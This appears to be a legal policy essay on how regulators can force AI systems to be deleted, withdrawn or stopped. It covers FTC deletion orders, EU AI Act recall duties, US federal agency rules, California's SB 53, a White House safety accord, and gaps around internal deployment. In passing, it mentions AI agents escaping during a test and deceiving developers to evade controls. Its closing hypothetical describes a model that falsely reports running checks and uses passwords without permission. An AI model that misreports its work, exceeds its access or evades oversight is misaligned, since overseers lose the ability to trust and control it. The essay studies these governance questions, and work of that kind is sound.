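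Under the settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos and "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" from its users' biometric information, the law firm Weil reports. Unlike a fine, deletion takes away the system's value, as a suspended permit does. In earlier cases, Google paid $170 million and Facebook $5 billion, but both kept the algorithms they had built with improperly obtained data. FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra called the Everalbum terms an "important course correction," according to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication.

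The FTC used the same remedy in 2022 against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-loss app for children. The companies had collected children's data without parental consent. They paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any algorithms derived from the data.

Both deletion orders were based on how the company got its data, not on how the model behaved. A model that deceives its users is therefore safe from such an order if its developer trained it lawfully. A company that has to delete a model can also train a replacement for the same job on lawful data. But it can't keep the original for internal use, because the order applies to the model itself.

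The words "in part" could make the remedy very harsh for a language model. If a developer had obtained one of a thousand training datasets illegally, it would have to delete the base model and every finished model made from it under the same wording, which an agency might well hesitate to demand.

The FTC accused Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, of using face recognition carelessly. Between 2012 and 2020 the company used it to look for suspected shoplifters, and employees followed and sometimes humiliated customers whom the system had wrongly identified, according to the complaint described in The Record's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using AI facial recognition following abuses*. Inside Privacy reports that the FTC alleged Rite Aid had failed to test the system's accuracy, make sure the images were good enough or take reasonable steps to train its staff.

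Rite Aid agreed in December 2023 not to use face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation, a corporation*, the company must also stop using any similar biometric system whose risks it cannot control. The FTC says Rite Aid also had to delete its images and any algorithms built from them, and direct third parties to do the same. The settlement would have let Rite Aid use face recognition again after five years, but the company closed its last stores in 2025. A supplier could still sell other shops software that was not built from Rite Aid's images, much as PredPol kept other customers after Los Angeles stopped using it.

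Biometric Update's *Rite Aid’s proposed biometrics ban would sideline it for 5 years* reported that Rite Aid denied wrongdoing and said it had stopped using the software more than three years earlier. If so, the ban did not end any active use. Still, the case shows that the FTC can act against a company that uses a system without selling it, if the use harms consumers.

The FTC has seldom ordered deletion. Washington Legal Foundation (2021) thought the Everalbum settlement was the first to require deleting technology built from the data, although a 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a bankrupt political consultancy, had similar wording. The FTC obtained such terms in 2023 from Edmodo, a school software company, and Ring, which makes doorbell cameras. With WW and Rite Aid, that makes at least six cases in five years.

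### Withdrawal and recall in the European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closer to an ordinary product safety law. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, border control or critical infrastructure. A provider (the Act's word for a developer or seller) that has reason to think such a system breaks the rules must immediately make it comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate." The provider can no longer do nothing, but because repair is an option, its decision is otherwise much the same as it would have been without the Act.

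*Withdrawal* means preventing a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. It stops new sales but does not affect customers who already have the system. *Recall* means getting the system back from the organizations that use it (its deployers), taking it out of service, or disabling it. If a European company found that its résumé-ranking software rejected older applicants unfairly, withdrawal would protect applicants to firms that had not yet bought the software, but protecting applicants to firms that already had it would require a recall.

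National authorities can also order these steps, normally giving the provider no more than 15 working days. A deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system is dangerous must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. The system can return once it meets the rules, or sooner in a role that is not high-risk, because the duties depend on its purpose. For example, the résumé software could sort a company's old invoices.

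None of these high-risk duties applies yet, so no provider has had to recall anything under them. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies as Regulation 2026/1744. Rules for hiring, education, migration and similar uses now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into products such as lifts and toys start on August 2, 2028, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

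Even after 2027, the Act would not cover some of the systems that have done the most harm, because it excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A European agency with a system like Michigan's MiDAS could argue that the Act did not apply.

Large language models fall under separate rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Omnibus kept August 2, 2026, as the starting date for this enforcement, as ComplexDiscovery noted. It also expanded the role of the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Four months into enforcement, no forced withdrawal of a model is publicly known.

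The Act can apply inside a company because it covers systems that a provider puts into service for its "own use." One exemption covers systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call this exemption narrow. A company that built a model to sell and then gave it to its researchers would struggle to qualify. A separate exemption covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, so engineers can study a faulty model at that stage without triggering the Act's duties.

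### Federal agencies and their suppliers

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 on how US agencies use AI. A use is *high-impact* under the memorandum when the system's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must follow minimum practices for each high-impact use, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. They had a year to comply, and they must stop any high-impact use that does not meet these practices.

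An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the budget office, and the agency must publish a summary. This process is weak because the officer works for the agency that wants to keep the system. A federal agency that depended on flawed software to pay people, as Michigan did, would have a good argument for a waiver, based on a dependence it had created itself.

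The memorandum allows redeployment, since an agency could move a system from deciding claims to summarizing documents that staff will read anyway. It does not cover national security systems, so it could not have kept Grok off classified networks. Outsiders cannot enforce it and can only ask the budget office to act, as Public Citizen did over Grok. There seems to be no public count of the systems agencies have stopped because of the memorandum, and without one it is impossible to tell whether agencies comply, obtain waivers or avoid calling a use high-impact.

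A contract can end a system's use faster than a law can. Standard US government contracts let an agency terminate for its own convenience, without showing that the supplier did anything wrong, although the agency may have to pay for work already done. A private customer can negotiate a similar right. But after a customer cancels, the supplier can still use the system itself and sell it to others.

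### California's law on internal use

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, explicitly covers how developers use their own models. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally will get around human oversight. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

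Developers also send California summaries of their assessments of these internal risks, usually every three months, and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, requires incident reports within 72 hours but, unlike California's, does not protect whistleblowers, according to Kwon and Casper. They found that neither law defines what counts as using a model "extensively" inside a company. The states receive risk summaries without the underlying test data and have no independent way to check what developers report.

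California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company promises in its framework that employees will not use a model that fails a certain test, the state can penalize it for breaking that promise. But SB 53 does not let the state order a developer to stop using a model, and the company can weaken its promise as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

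The definition of a reportable incident is also open to dispute. It includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception greatly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behavior. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which happened during a test, a company could argue that the exception applied, and the state could reply that the test wasn't designed to make the agents escape.

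No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known so far. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that a class action over the Hugging Face break-in cites the law but rests on a California statute about unauthorized computer access. The developers' summaries are confidential. From 2027, the state must publish anonymized information about incidents each year, which should give the first indication of how often companies report them.

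### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor assesses them, and a committee of independent directors oversees the arrangement.

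The accord originally had no dates. On December 3 the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

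The internal team and the board committee must make sure the company fixes any problems they identify. None of the four layers requires the company to stop a model, delete it or keep staff from using it during the repair. If an auditor found that a company's monitors missed half of its agents' unauthorized actions, the company could keep running the agents while it improved the monitors.

The accord's main advantage is that its monitoring starts during training, long before a product reaches customers. The accord may also help information reach the top of a company. Duball cites New York Times reporting that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in. A team that reported to independent directors could have taken those concerns to them. The directors might still not have acted, since they too answer for a company that profits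 from moving quickly.

The accord has no enforcement mechanism, and an auditor does not make a company pay for harm to others. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center objected, in a comment to NPR that Duball also quotes, that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the danger from companies "whose costs are borne by the American people."

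### Does internal use escape the law?

Most product law takes effect when a company sells something. That works well for cars and toys, which mainly endanger the buyer, but METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that it is inadequate for AI because it overlooks internal deployment.

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) builds on a longer report that Apollo published earlier that year on the risks of internal deployment. It identifies automated AI research as one of the most consequential and worrying uses of an internal model.

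Kwon and Casper add that an internal model can be more dangerous than the public version of the same model. Developers often give staff "helpful-only" versions, which are not trained to refuse harmful requests, and may let these models change production code or start new training runs. Developers can also alter an internal model continuously, so an assessment from March may not describe the model in use in June.

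Outsiders find many flaws in public products because customers complain, and researchers and journalists test them. A system used only internally gets no such complaints or outside tests. A bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let regulators demand code and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. The bill also provides for enforcement only after external release. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, where a company must submit its plans before the trial starts.

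The EU's "own use" wording and SB 53 both cover some internal use of AI systems. Laws on computer intrusion and negligence also apply whether or not a model was for sale, as the suits over Hugging Face show. But these laws mostly apply after someone outside the developer has been harmed and has found out who caused it. They do little about a flaw that has so far damaged only the developer's own work, or that nobody else knows about.

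A more difficult objection is that stricter rules would discourage disclosure. If reporting a flaw meant having to stop using the model, a developer would have a reason to describe the flaw as minor or to avoid looking for it. Let S be what the developer would lose by stopping, d the chance that someone discovers a flaw it has hidden, and F the penalty for hiding it. Considering only money, the developer does better to report when

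S < d × F

If a company has a 10 percent chance of being caught hiding a flaw, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation gives concealment an expected cost of $100,000. Almost any useful model is worth more than that, so a duty to stop backed by this penalty would probably lead to concealment. Under the EU's limit of 3 percent of annual turnover, a company with €50 billion in turnover could be fined €1.5 billion, which raises the expected cost to €150 million at the same chance of detection. The objection that a duty to stop encourages concealment is therefore much weaker when penalties are large. Protecting employees who report flaws also helps, because it makes detection more likely.

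Lawmakers could also separate the duty to report a flaw from the duty to remove the system, so that an early report leads to monitoring and only a repeated or severe failure leads to a ban. SB 53 in effect stops at reporting. Developers therefore risk little by reporting honestly, but the state can do little about what they report.

### A barred model at work inside the company

Suppose a large AI developer in San Francisco trains a general-purpose model for worldwide sale. Tests show that the model falsely reports running checks and uses passwords without permission. The company's safety committee bars it from sale. Two weeks later, the company's engineers start using it to write and repair internal software because it is faster than their previous model.

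| Instrument | Does it apply? | What could it require? |
|---|---|---|
| FTC deletion order | Only if the company broke consumer law, for instance in how it got the training data | Deletion, including the internal copy |
| EU high-risk duties | No, even after 2027, because ordinary coding is not a high-risk use | Nothing |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Uncertain | Risk controls, restriction or withdrawal |
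| M-25-21 | No, because the company is not a federal agency | Nothing |
| SB 53 | Yes | A published framework, risk summaries and incident reports |
| White House accord | Yes, if the company signed it | Monitoring, an audit and repair of known problems |

The uncertainty about the EU rules comes partly from the Act's introductory text, under which the obligations for general-purpose models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Using the model to write a script that tidies the company's test files would probably qualify, but using it to write the code that runs the company's public chatbot might not, because the chatbot depends on that code. The company could also argue that it had never put the model into service in the EU, because the engineers and computers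 are all in California.

Other laws would apply if the facts changed slightly. If the company told customers it had stopped using the model, the FTC could treat the statement as deception. If the model used a stolen password to enter another firm's computers, that firm could sue. If the company used the model to rank its European employees for promotion, the EU AI Act's high-risk duties would apply from December 2027, even though the model would do less damage to software than before.

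As long as the company uses the model only for coding, SB 53 is the strongest law that clearly applies. It would require the company to assess the risk of the model escaping oversight and to send California a summary of that assessment. The company could still use the model unless its own framework prohibited it, and the safety committee's decision would not prohibit it if that decision covered only sales. The ban on internal coding would be enforceable only if it was in the published framework before the engineers asked for the model.
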